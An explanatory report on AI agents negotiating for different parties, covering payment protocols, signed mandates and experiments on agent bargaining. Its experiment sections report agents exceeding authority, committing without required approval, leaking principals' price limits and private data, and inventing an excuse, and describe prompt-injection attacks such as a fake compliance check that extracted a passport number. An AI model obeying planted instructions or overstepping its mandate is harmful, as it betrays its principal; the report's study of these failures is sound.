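# Governing negotiations between AI agents: external review, transparency rules and human mediators

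## How AI agents negotiate for different parties

An AI agent is a program that acts for its user as well as answering questions. It searches catalogues, sends messages, fills in forms and makes payments, and it now usually runs on a large language model. Two agents negotiate when they work for people or organisations with different interests and trade offers until they reach terms or give up. The person, company or state an agent negotiates for is its principal. The program that makes, answers or accepts offers is the negotiating agent, and the other side's principal and agent together are the counterparty.

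AI agents that negotiate for others raise the same concerns as brokers, lawyers and purchasing managers. They may exceed their instructions, bargain badly, or agree to something their principal later rejects. Unlike human representatives, however, they cannot be held responsible for what they do. Birch (2026) observes in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk written for Nordic merchants, that agents have no money, rights or liabilities, so a person or company has to be responsible for each one. Oversight therefore has to cover the principals as well as the agents.

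### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer wants 1,000 units of a component. Its agent may pay up to $100 a unit, and the supplier's agent needs at least $80. Each figure is a reservation price, the worst price that party would still accept. The gap between them is the surplus, which is $20 a unit, or $20,000 in total. At a price of p dollars, the buyer keeps (100 − p) × 1,000 and the supplier gets (p − 80) × 1,000, so each $1 increase in the price moves $1,000 from the buyer to the supplier without changing the total. If the supplier needed at least $105, there would be no surplus, and two competent agents should end the negotiation without a deal.

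The deal begins when the buyer gives its agent a mandate, a statement of what the agent may agree to. Here, the agent may buy 1,000 units of a particular component for no more than $100 each, and its authority expires on Friday. In the next stage, discovery, the agent looks for suppliers and learns which of them will deal with a software agent.

The agents trade offers under a negotiation protocol, which sets what messages they may send, in what order, and when an offer becomes binding. The buyer's agent might open at $84 and the supplier's at $98, then move to $88 and $95 before agreeing on $91, which gives the buyer $9,000 of the surplus and the supplier $11,000. The rule on when an offer binds needs the most care. If "we can do $91" commits the supplier as soon as its agent sends it, the buyer can hold the supplier to that price, but if it is only an indication, either side can still walk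 away. Commitment is the step at which an acceptance turns the terms into an obligation. Payment and delivery come later, perhaps by weeks and through other systems, and a mistake about quantity or price may not be discovered until then.

Negotiations are seldom about price alone. Activant Capital's *Agentic Procurement* (2026), a survey by a venture investor, also lists payment terms, delivery, service levels and compliance as things that purchasing agents can trade. Including more terms can increase the surplus. If paying a month early costs the buyer $500 and saves the supplier $2,000, adding early payment to the deal increases the surplus by $1,500, to $21,500.

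The IT company Cognizant built a hotel-booking demonstration of such a deal. Its *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) lists the dangers of leaving the bargaining to language models: an agent may reveal private information, accept an unfavourable price, or concede more than its authority allows. In the component deal, a supplier's agent that learns of the $100 ceiling can hold out for $99 and take $19,000 of the $20,000. A simple check would catch a buyer's agent that broke its mandate by accepting $103, but poor bargaining that ends at $99 is harder to police because it breaks no rule.

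### What the technical layers carry

The word "protocol" also refers to the technical standards that connect agents, which are separate from the rules of bargaining. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets agents from different makers find one another and exchange work. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reduces it to four objects: a card that describes the agent, a task, a message, and an artifact, which is the task's output. The other agent's model, memory, tools and plans stay hidden. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers an agent's use of tools and data, so the buyer's agent might use it to look up stock levels or the purchasing budget. Agent payment protocols let software complete a checkout or move money within limits. OpenAI and Stripe released one in September 2025, and Google has another.

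A2A, which reached version 1.0 in March 2026, is a standard for delegation, in which one agent hands work to another. Bargaining fits into it awkwardly. A task can end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and "completed" means that the work has finished, not that a contract exists. None of A2A's four objects is an offer, an acceptance or a limit on authority, so two companies that want to bargain over A2A must define those themselves. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly lists the questions a company should answer before it connects its agents to anyone else's: which operations only read information, which legally bind the company, and which decisions have to go to a person.

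The payment layer comes closer to addressing authority, because its credentials can carry a hard spending limit. Activant likens them to a corporate expense card. But a credential with a $100,000 cap would allow the component order at $99 a unit as readily as at $81, because the cap does not test whether the price is fair. Birch points out that the Visa and Mastercard schemes show that an agent has registered with a card network but do not, on their own, prove who its principal is or what that principal approved. Signed mandates are meant to close that gap by putting the principal's limits into a form that others can verify.

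### Buying, bargaining and setting prices

Much of what people call agent negotiation is shopping at posted prices, where the buyer's agent can only accept or refuse the seller's terms. For example, the supplier lists the component at $95, and the buyer's agent orders it because the price is below its $100 ceiling. The law firm Sheppard Mullin describes the two usual forms in *When AI Clicks "Pay"* (2026). In assisted buying, the user approves each payment. In a more automatic version, the user sets conditions in advance, such as a fall in price, and the software buys once they are met. Neither form involves a counteroffer. The buyer still gets part of the surplus, $5,000 in this case, but the seller alone sets the split.

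Bargaining over terms starts when the buyer's agent can answer $95 with $88 and somebody on the other side can reply.

Algorithmic pricing is another separate activity. A seller's program uses data on demand, stock or rivals' prices to set the posted price, and may raise it from $95 to $97 without exchanging any messages with a buyer. The main worry is that competing sellers' programs might keep prices high together. Collusion is conduct by competing sellers or buyers that holds prices away from the competitive level, with or without an explicit agreement.

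In practice, the line between negotiating and buying at a posted price is not always clear. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a Gartner survey in which 39% of senior marketing leaders had tailored product information, pricing or offers to decision-making by machines and agents. A buyer's agent that is offered a price computed for agents is still buying at a posted price, though probably not the one a human visitor would see.

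### What was in use in late 2026

Companies that use AI to negotiate do so mostly with their suppliers. The best-known system is Pactum's, which has negotiated with Walmart's suppliers for several years. According to Fortune (2021), the large buyer first specifies what it values and how far the software may concede. A chatbot then asks the supplier questions to learn its preferences, and looks for the terms worth most to the buyer that the supplier would still find satisfactory. In an early report, *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, Fox Business cited Pactum's figures of 2,000 simultaneous negotiations and an average saving of 3%, and reported that about 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person.

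Activant, drawing on Pactum's material, reports that 68% of suppliers reached agreement and that payment terms were extended by an average of 35 days. These figures come from the vendor and measure the buyer's gain. On the component order at $90 a unit, 35 more days of credit would cost a supplier that borrows at 8% a year about $690.

PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) lists Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as firms that run AI negotiators at scale and on binding terms. Firms value these agents less for their skill than for the number of suppliers they can reach. According to Procurement Magazine (2026), purchasing teams never negotiate with the vast majority of their suppliers because they lack the staff, while strategic contracts still call for human judgement.

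In the Pactum system as Fortune described it, however, the agent represents only one party, and a supplier's employee types the replies. Similarly, Activant describes voice agents from HappyRobot negotiating freight rates by telephone for DHL, Ryder and others. In Activant's view, sellers still lack agents that answer a buyer's agent with a counteroffer. Activant invests in this field and calls the gap an opportunity, so its view calls for some caution. But its essay also presents procurement as the first agent-to-agent market, and an investor making that case would have good reason to cite live deals between two agents if it knew of any. Activant instead cites Forrester's forecast that one in five business sellers would face agent-led quote negotiations during 2026. In September 2026, PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (2026) still said that buyer and supplier agents "may eventually"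 negotiate payment timing.

Consumer agents have drawn more attention. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, on September 8, 2026, and promised in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that it could negotiate for its users. Within about six weeks, Muse had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada, and over a quarter of them had shopped with it, spending an average of more than $200 per purchase, according to Marketing Brew's report on Meta's earnings call, *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption*. Meta's chief AI officer said that Muse had negotiated a cable bill down by $85 a month, according to International Business Times Australia's *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses*. A company's anecdote about one bill is weak evidence of how often this happens or who Muse negotiates with.

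Most measured consumer activity by AI agents looks like buying at posted prices. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which covers orders across the fraud-prevention company Forter's network of merchants, found that only 20% of agent orders in the week of November 23 went through a commerce protocol. The others presumably went through the shops' ordinary checkout pages, where an agent fills the cart and enters the card details but has no one to negotiate with.

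The sums are also small. Stripe recorded about $20 million in agent orders through its Link wallet from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, or 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, citing the *New York Times*). Link carries only part of Stripe's agent traffic, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026), which also cites a broader estimate from the consultancy Bain that agents account for 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. These shares may soon be out of date because agent orders are growing very fast from this base. Forter counted 197 times as many as in the 2025 peak season.

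Agents are also limited by how well they handle basic shopping tasks. Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask the right questions, and negotiating a better price would not make up for buying the wrong product.

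Bargaining between two agents that represent different parties happens mainly in trials and demonstrations. In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents for 69 employees closed 186 deals with one another, according to Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026). Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) says that agents that complete transactions with one another are "not practical yet" because people do not trust them to negotiate binding prices. That seems about right for two agents bargaining with each other, but it is too strong for machine bargaining in general, since Walmart's software already signs agreements with human suppliers.

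Meta has extended Muse to small businesses, where it can talk directly to customers. UNN's *Zuckerberg wants to create a giant online network of AI agents* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive wants a network in which Muse agents work with one another. Meta also expects to profit from a small fee on transactions. In a sale between two Muse users, Meta would then run both agents and earn money when the deal closed.

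### Where oversight can act

Before the talks, a principal can narrow the agent's mandate and test the agent. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, Digiday reports. The component buyer could also run its agent against simulated suppliers to see whether it reveals the $100 ceiling. Sellers can refuse to deal with an agent at this stage. Amazon confirmed in September that it had blocked Muse from its shop, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, from a workshop held with the Brookings Institution, proposes standard agent IDs and evaluations of how agents behave when they interact with other systems.

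During a negotiation, rules can require an agent to disclose certain facts, and a monitor can watch its messages. In Muse, a separate program called the Sentinel must approve whatever the agent sends to the internet. A neutral mediator can also help the two sides agree but cannot impose terms. A coded arbiter is a neutral program that takes limits or bids from both sides and uses fixed rules to compute a deal or report that none exists.

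Human approval, a decision by the principal or its staff to allow a deal, naturally comes just before the agent commits to it. Muse, for example, checks with its user before it makes a purchase. However, a manager who sees "$99, within limit" can refuse the price but cannot tell from that line that the supplier would have accepted $91.

Sheppard Mullin advises companies to keep auditable records of the scope of an agent's mandate, the agent's action and the resulting transaction. External review, in which someone independent of the operator examines an agent, its records or its results, depends on such records. Private terms may already have assigned responsibility before a review begins. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports that Target's conditions treat an agent's purchases as authorised by the shopper.

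Some harms appear only across a whole market. In its memo, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for continuous monitoring and incident reporting at the level of interacting systems. Suppose, in the component example, that ten suppliers' agents all refuse to go below $97. Each sale would be within the buyer's ceiling and properly approved, and the logs would show no problems. Only someone who can compare prices across the ten sellers could ask why none of them will go to $90.

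## What experiments have found when agents bargain

Most of the evidence on how agents bargain with each other comes from experiments. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run two markets in which agents traded real belongings on behalf of its employees. Other researchers have built simulations in which they set both sides' limits, so they can work out exactly what an agent gained or gave away.

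### Stronger models get better prices

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market, much like classified ads, that the company ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude interviewed each of the 69 participants for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the office messaging system without asking participants for approval. Anthropic does not recommend omitting this approval outside an experiment.

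Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people brought in the goods and handed them over. Its 186 deals totaled just over $4,000. Participants learned which market was real only after they had answered a survey about the results of all four.

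Because the models were assigned at random, Anthropic could compare what the same item sold for under different agents. If people had chosen their own model, keen hagglers with better goods might have picked Opus, and their higher prices would have been weak evidence about the model. Using 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, to the same buyer. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

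Although the models were assigned at random, which deals took place was not random. Anthropic notes that the estimates might overstate Opus's effect on price if Opus was better at finding promising trades.

The participants showed little sign of noticing the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. In the two mixed markets, 28 people had Opus in one and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred the results of their Opus market and 11 preferred those of their Haiku market, a split that could easily be chance.

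Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise that they are worse off. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on prices. At least 20 of the 28 people surveyed would have had to prefer Opus for the usual statistical test to show a significant preference, so the survey could have missed a moderate one. The fairness scale also has unfairness at both ends, so deals tilted in opposite directions can average out to 4. Still, the participants could see the results of all four markets, far more than an ordinary customer would see.

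The setting was also unusually friendly. The participants were volunteers from the company that developed both models, and they were trading with colleagues with little money at stake. One asked for an agent that would come across as "nice and not a haggler". Project Deal is good evidence that the choice of model can change the price, but a manufacturer cannot use it to estimate how large the effect would be on its own orders.

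An earlier simulation found a similar gap among models from several developers. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, paired nine models with one another as buyers and sellers of electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents saw the retail price. The buyer's agent also had a budget, and the seller's agent had a wholesale cost estimated by another language model. In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, acted for both sides. When a weaker model bought from DeepSeek-R1, the buyer paid 1% to 2% more than in the baseline. When a weaker model sold to it, the seller received 7% to 14% less.

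The 14% is the fall in the sale price, although Stanford HAI's news article about the study, *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), describes it as lost profit. Since the seller's costs stay the same, the percentage loss of profit would be larger. The figures come from 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, with an average price of about $1.4 million, so homes presumably account for most of the effect.

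Even a 2% higher price can cut a buyer's gain by much more than 2%. On the component order, a price 2% above $90 would cost the buyer $1,800, or 18% of the $10,000 it would otherwise have gained.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the seller's model affected the price much more than the buyer's did. In Project Deal, a stronger model helped buyers and sellers about equally, perhaps because second-hand goods have no retail price for a seller to defend.

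### Telling an agent to bargain hard did little

Some participants in Project Deal told their agents to negotiate aggressively. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Buyers who told their agents to be aggressive did not pay less either. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one negotiated throughout as a cowboy down on his luck, as its principal had asked.

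Anthropic's second market, described in *Project Swap* (September 2026), produced a similar result. The company ran a book exchange among employees in six offices, then repeated every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

This may not hold generally. Anthropic notes that its finding on instructions is in some tension with a 2025 paper by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform. If Anthropic's finding does hold more widely, it is bad news for principals, who can rewrite their instructions whenever they like but have little means of judging the model behind a service.

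### A short interview leaves a lot out

Project Swap mainly tested whether an agent could learn what its principal wanted. Each participant brought in a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. An agent then tried to trade the book for one they would like more. To check the agent's understanding, the researchers asked participants to rank ten books and compared each person's ranking with the agent's, one pair of books at a time.

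The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent ordered about 27 correctly, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is a weak basis for spending someone's money. The company concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented.

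A better negotiator would not solve that problem. In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The price may have been excellent, and a spending limit would not have stopped the purchase. The component buyer could have the same problem if its agent knew only the $100 ceiling. The agent might accept a later delivery date to get another $2 off, with no way of knowing that the delay would idle the production line.

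### Choosing among many sellers

An agent that picks the wrong seller gains little from bargaining well. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study the whole process, from search to payment. Customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a contractor, questioned the businesses' agents, received priced proposals and paid for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

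Each customer wanted particular items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The researchers scored a purchase as its value to the customer minus the price, and set that value at twice the average price of the items. Someone who wanted a $10 meal with outdoor seating would gain $10 from a restaurant that offered both. At a restaurant with no outdoor seating, the meal would be worth nothing and the customer would lose $10.

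When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. Even then, the leading commercial models did better than a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored the extras.

Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 lowered customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. They also tended to accept the first proposal that arrived, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers. A component buyer using such an agent might pay $95 to the first supplier that answered, even though another was about to offer $88.

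Bansal and colleagues suspect that their design contributed to the problem with long lists. An agent that talks to many unsuitable sellers fills its working memory with irrelevant text and is more likely to receive a poor proposal first. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning in this test, and none of the models is newer than autumn 2025, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. The preference for early offers is more worrying because every model showed it and sellers could exploit it by replying faster.

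### Broken limits and leaked limits

Zhu and colleagues gave buyer agents budgets ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. At the lowest budget, no deal could suit both sides and the agents should have walked away, but they sometimes bought anyway. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went over budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the other seven models did so in 0.4% to 4.8%. No model exceeded a budget at or above the retail price. As sellers, the same two models were the most likely to accept less than their cost. Stanford HAI gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent agreed to $900.

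These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because GPT-3.5 was already old when the study appeared and newer models have replaced the other eight. The best evidence on more recent models comes from *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), which tests 17 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) released in 2025 and 2026.

Liu's test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 1,764 scenarios, such as refund disputes, medical bills and private sales. The agent gets a mandate with two thresholds. Applied to the component order, such a mandate would let the agent accept anything up to $90 on its own, require it to ask about prices between $90 and $100, and forbid anything higher. The agent also receives private facts about its principal, some of which would be tempting to mention. In 30% of the scenarios the principal tightens the limit partway through, and in 10% no acceptable deal exists.

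The main score, called faithful success, counts an episode only if the agent reaches the right outcome without breaking its principal's limit, exceeding its authority or revealing a secret. The models scored from 6% to 75%. A simple program with fixed rules scored 92%, so the tasks were solvable, although Liu wrote that program knowing how the scenarios worked. Across all the models, 48% of the agreements involved at least one breach.

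Fifteen of the 17 models agreed to terms beyond the hard limit in 6% of episodes or fewer, and the other two were very small models. Agents acted without permission more often. Depending on the model, between 2% and 23% of episodes included an agreement made without the required approval or a protected document shared without consent. After a principal had tightened the limit, 13% of the agreements met the old limit but not the new one.

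The models found it much harder to keep their principal's limit secret than to stay within it. They stated the limit to the other side in 2% to 80% of episodes, and 16 of the 17 models revealed it more often than they broke it. In one case, an agent asked for $165 but threatened in the same sentence to make a formal complaint if the two sides could not agree on at least $145, and it got $145.

Liu could measure the effect of disclosing an agent's limit because the counterparty in the test followed a script. Once it learned the limit, it offered exactly that amount and refused to move. The rule-based program normally secured 70% of the gain available to its principal, but it secured nothing when its messages included one sentence stating the limit. When Liu added a similar sentence to the messages of two language models, their share of the gain fell by about 30 percentage points in the cases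 that allowed a clean comparison.

These losses are close to a worst case because, as Liu acknowledges, language models often fail to take advantage of a limit they have learned. But Zhu and colleagues did see language models exploit such a limit. Sellers' agents asked for the budget early in the conversation, and many buyers' agents revealed it despite instructions to avoid this. The sellers' agents then based their offers on it, and some buyers paid more than the retail price.

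A generous budget could hurt the buyer in another way. In the same study, the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest ones, because agents with larger budgets tended to accept any price within them. A principal who sets a high ceiling as a precaution may therefore pay more on every deal.

Liu tried several remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Adding a checklist of an agent's duties to the prompt made no significant difference to faithful success. A longer set of instructions from another benchmark reduced breaches but also cut the share of episodes that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%. Code that blocked unauthorised commitments removed nearly all of them but had no effect on leaks, because it did not check the messages.

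Liu ran the open models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low, and did not test the leading commercial models, which might do considerably better.

### Manipulation by the other side

Prompt injection means planting instructions for a language model in text it has to read. In one of Liu's scenarios, the counterparty's message included a fake compliance check that required AI agents to confirm the account holder's passport number and home address. Google's Gemma-4-12B supplied both.

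The models followed planted instructions in 5% to 57% of the episodes that contained them. To isolate the effect of language, Liu ran each situation with a cooperative counterparty and again with one that made the same concessions but used different language. Planted instructions raised the share of episodes with a breach by 16 percentage points. Inventing a reason to ask for private information raised it by four points. False deadlines and made-up company policies, both familiar human sales tactics, had almost no effect.

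Tougher bargaining also reduced faithful success, by seven points when the other side made very low opening offers and conceded slowly, and by nine when it stonewalled. When a company's representative falsely claimed that an offer was final and nobody else could review it, the agents asked to escalate only 56% of the time.

A model that does well overall can still be easy to manipulate. Gemma-4-31B had the second-highest score in the test, at 71%, but it followed injected instructions in 31% of the relevant episodes. A much smaller model from the same family, which scored 25%, followed them in only 5%. A company that chose its agent by overall score could therefore pick one more exposed to this attack.

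An agent can also encounter manipulation before bargaining starts. Bansal and colleagues designed restaurant descriptions with fake awards, invented reviews and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Other descriptions contained text disguised as a system instruction to make customers' agents choose that restaurant regardless of the alternatives. Because an agent reads these descriptions while searching, a monitor that checked only the negotiation messages would miss them.

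An agent can mislead the other side without anyone planning a deception. In Project Deal, an agent arranging for someone to spend a day with a dog apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic thinks Claude was imitating a person online. The invented excuse did no harm, but an invented claim about the condition of a used car could start a legal dispute.

### Which failures would a principal notice?

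These experiments point to five kinds of failure. The table applies each one to the component order, assuming the buyer sees the final terms but does not read the negotiation.

| Failure | How it might happen | What the buyer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal skill | The agent settles at $97 where a stronger one would have reached $91 | An order within the limit |
| Poor knowledge of the principal | The agent accepts late delivery in return for a lower price | A good price, then an idle production line |
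| Exceeded authority | The agent agrees to $103, or to $95 without the approval required above $90 | The wrong price, or an approval missing from the file |
| Leaked secrets | The agent tells the supplier that its ceiling is $100 | A price close to $100, with no explanation |
| Manipulation | Planted text in the supplier's message leads the agent to accept its first offer | An ordinary order |

A simple check against an agent's mandate shows whether it exceeded its authority. Principals will often notice when an agent misunderstood what they wanted, since they are the best judges of that, but they may notice only when the goods arrive. They may also never hear about the alternatives. Someone who takes home a tolerable book from an exchange, for example, does not know which better ones their agent passed over.

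Anthropic needed parallel markets and repeated sales of the same goods to measure weak bargaining. A retailer with thousands of suppliers could try a similar test by giving different agents comparable orders, but a person selling one bicycle has nothing to compare the price with.

Leaks and manipulation leave evidence in the messages, which the principal's own agent could save. Few people would want to read them all, though, since they used an agent to avoid negotiating. The price alone is a poor guide to whether they should, because an agent can behave improperly and still get a good price. In Liu's test, 29% of the agreements that involved a breach still gave the principal better terms than the limit required.

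## Proving what an agent may agree to

Exceeded authority is the failure in that table that a counterparty can most easily help to prevent, and it has good reason to. Any program can write "I am buying 1,000 units for the manufacturer", and a supplier that starts production because of that message may later learn that the manufacturer never authorised the order. Contract law determines who then bears the loss, but to check the agent's authority beforehand, the supplier needs a statement of it that the manufacturer has signed and the agent cannot change.

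### From signature to revocation

For the component order, the signed mandate might contain these terms.

| Term | Entry in the mandate |
|---|---|
| Principal | The manufacturer, with its public key |
| Agent | The purchasing agent's own public key |
| Goods and quantity | 1,000 units of the named component in total |
| Price limit | No more than $100 a unit |
| Cumulative cap | No more than $100,000 across all orders, including delivery |
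| Expiry | Friday at 5 p.m. |
| Status | Where to check that the mandate is still valid |

The manufacturer signs the mandate with a private key, a number that only it holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one digit of the mandate has changed.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) details how this could work for purchases. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent drafts the mandate, but a separate program that may not use a language model shows the terms to the principal and collects the signature. Without these safeguards, an agent that had misread its instructions or been misled by planted text could set its own ceiling of $120.

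The agent then presents the mandate to the supplier and signs the order with its own private key. Because the mandate names the agent's public key, a thief who copied the mandate could not use it. The supplier's software checks both signatures, the expiry time and whether the order fits the terms. AP2 requires ordinary code for these checks, since the other side might manipulate a language model into approving the order.

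A valid signature shows only that whoever holds the key signed the mandate. Someone the supplier trusts still has to confirm that the key belongs to the manufacturer. AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows an outside issuer, such as a bank, to give the principal a credential that works with any number of agents. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent can vouch for the principal's consent, but then every seller has to decide whether to trust that company.

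Once the agents settle on $91, the supplier writes up the final order and signs it. The buyer's agent then signs a hash of that order, a short code computed from its text. Changing the text changes the code, so nobody can reuse the approval for an order at $99. In AP2, a mandate is "open" while it contains only limits and "closed" once it is tied to a particular order.

If the manufacturer learns on Wednesday that it no longer needs the parts, telling its agent may not be enough. In Liu's tests, agents sometimes followed the old limit after a principal had tightened it, and an agent under an attacker's control could ignore the message altogether. The supplier therefore has to learn of the cancellation too. One method is a status list, on which the issuer publishes the mandates it has cancelled and which the supplier checks before accepting an order. Coetzee includes such lists in an Internet-Draft,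 a proposal to the body that sets the internet's technical standards. Suppliers need to check the list often. If the manufacturer cancels at 12:05 and the supplier last checked at noon, an order at 12:10 will still go through.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* relies more on short expiry times. It also advises that agents let users manage their active mandates, but puts management through an outside wallet out of scope.

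The cumulative cap is harder to enforce because no single supplier can check it. An agent could show the same mandate to two suppliers and order 1,000 units from each at $91. Each would see a valid order for $91,000, while the manufacturer would owe $182,000. Under AP2, agents are not supposed to reuse a mandate until they have a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed, and wallets and card networks can reject overlapping orders. For repeat purchases, whoever checks the budget has to keep a running total.

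EMVCo, the technical body that manages the specifications for card payments, has proposed a shared service called "Intent Services". The service, still in draft, would let the parties to a payment register what a consumer authorised and look up how much of that authorisation remains.

### Hiding the ceiling from the supplier

The mandate in the table reveals the $100 ceiling, which could cost the manufacturer the $9,000 it would have gained at $91. Showing the mandate only after the agents have agreed on a price would protect the manufacturer on this order, but the supplier would then know the ceiling when negotiating next month's. The supplier does not have this problem under AP2, because it signs the order at the agreed price and never has to reveal its $80 floor.

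AP2 hides the buyer's spending limit from the merchant by splitting the mandate in two. The merchant gets a checkout mandate, which lists the acceptable goods, quantities and sellers. The spending limit is in a separate payment mandate, which goes to the buyer's wallet, the card network and the payment processor. If the order is within the limit, the wallet releases a payment token, which shows the merchant that the price is acceptable.

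This separation can fail when one company plays several roles, which AP2 allows. A supplier that processes its own payments, for example, could see the spending limit. In AP2's example of an unattended purchase, the payment token also contains the payment mandates and passes through the merchant, so the limit stays secret only if the merchant cannot read the token.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal the ceiling if the supplier can ask as often as it likes. Suppose it knows the ceiling is a whole number of dollars from $80 to $111. It asks about $96 (yes), $104 (no), $100 (yes), $102 (no) and $101 (no). After five questions, it knows the ceiling is $100. AP2 makes such probing harder because the buyer's agent has to sign each order before the wallet will check it.

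AP2 and Mastercard's scheme also use selective disclosure, which replaces details in the signed mandate with hashes and lets the agent reveal only the details each party needs. AP2 adds random text to each detail before hashing it, so that nobody can identify a hidden detail by trying every likely value. A supplier could find its own name on the list of permitted sellers without seeing its rivals' names. Selective disclosure can't hide the ceiling from whoever compares $91 with it.

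Cryptography can remove even that requirement. A simple version for whole-dollar prices uses a chain of hashes. The manufacturer picks a long random number, *s*, and applies a hash function, H, to it 100 times. It puts the result, H¹⁰⁰(*s*), in the mandate in place of the price limit and gives *s* to its agent. To prove that it may pay $91, the agent sends the supplier H⁹(*s*). The supplier applies H another 91 times and gets H¹⁰⁰(*s*), which matches the signed value. It cannot tell that H had already been applied nine times, so it learns only that the ceiling is at least $91. To justify $103, the agent would need a number that gives *s* after three hashes, which is practically impossible to find.

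The agent should send this proof only for the agreed price, because the supplier would learn from a proof for $95 that the buyer can afford $95. AP2's *Payment Mandate* does not define a limit that uses this kind of hidden comparison. Developers can add new types of limit, but a verifier that does not recognise one has to treat it as failed, so wallets and processors would need to adopt the method first. Cryptography also cannot keep the ceiling secret if the agent reveals it in conversation, as Liu's models often did.

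### What the payment schemes would check

AP2 has no standard entry for a unit price, so the manufacturer would list the component with a quantity of 1,000 and cap the payment at $100,000. For a single order, this has the same effect as a limit of $100 per unit, because AP2 requires exactly the listed quantity in one checkout. The agent would need a second mandate to split the order between two suppliers. The standard checkout limits cover sellers and goods but not delivery dates, so an agent could accept late delivery in return for $2 off and still pass the checks.

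Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) uses a similar chain of signatures. A credential provider vouches for the key on the user's device for about a year. The device then signs a mandate, valid for between 24 hours and 30 days, that sets the limits and names the agent's key. The agent signs the order with a signature that lasts about five minutes. Software can enforce limits on the amount, payee and merchant, but a product's name, brand, colour and size are included only for information.

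American Express involves the card issuer earlier, so the issuer knows what the customer wanted before the agent buys anything. In its Intent Intelligence framework, the customer approves instructions, such as a merchant and a maximum budget, and the system creates an identifier and a token that represents the main limits. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* explains that the agent exchanges the token for a payment credential that works only within those limits.

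American Express also plans to protect cardholders from charges caused by agents' errors. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), the protection would require a registered agent and an authenticated record of the customer's instructions. It might not apply to instructions such as "best" or "really nice", because nobody can verify whether a purchase satisfied them.

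All of these schemes are for purchases, and most were designed for consumers with payment cards. A negotiated supply contract would also need limits on terms such as warranties and late-delivery penalties, and the buyer and supplier would have to define those limits themselves.

### Identifiers and registries

A mandate shows the supplier what an agent may buy, but it might not show who runs the agent or whether the agent has placed false orders with other suppliers. An agent identifier would link the agent to its operator, and a registry would record who is responsible for each identifier and whether the identifier is still in good standing.

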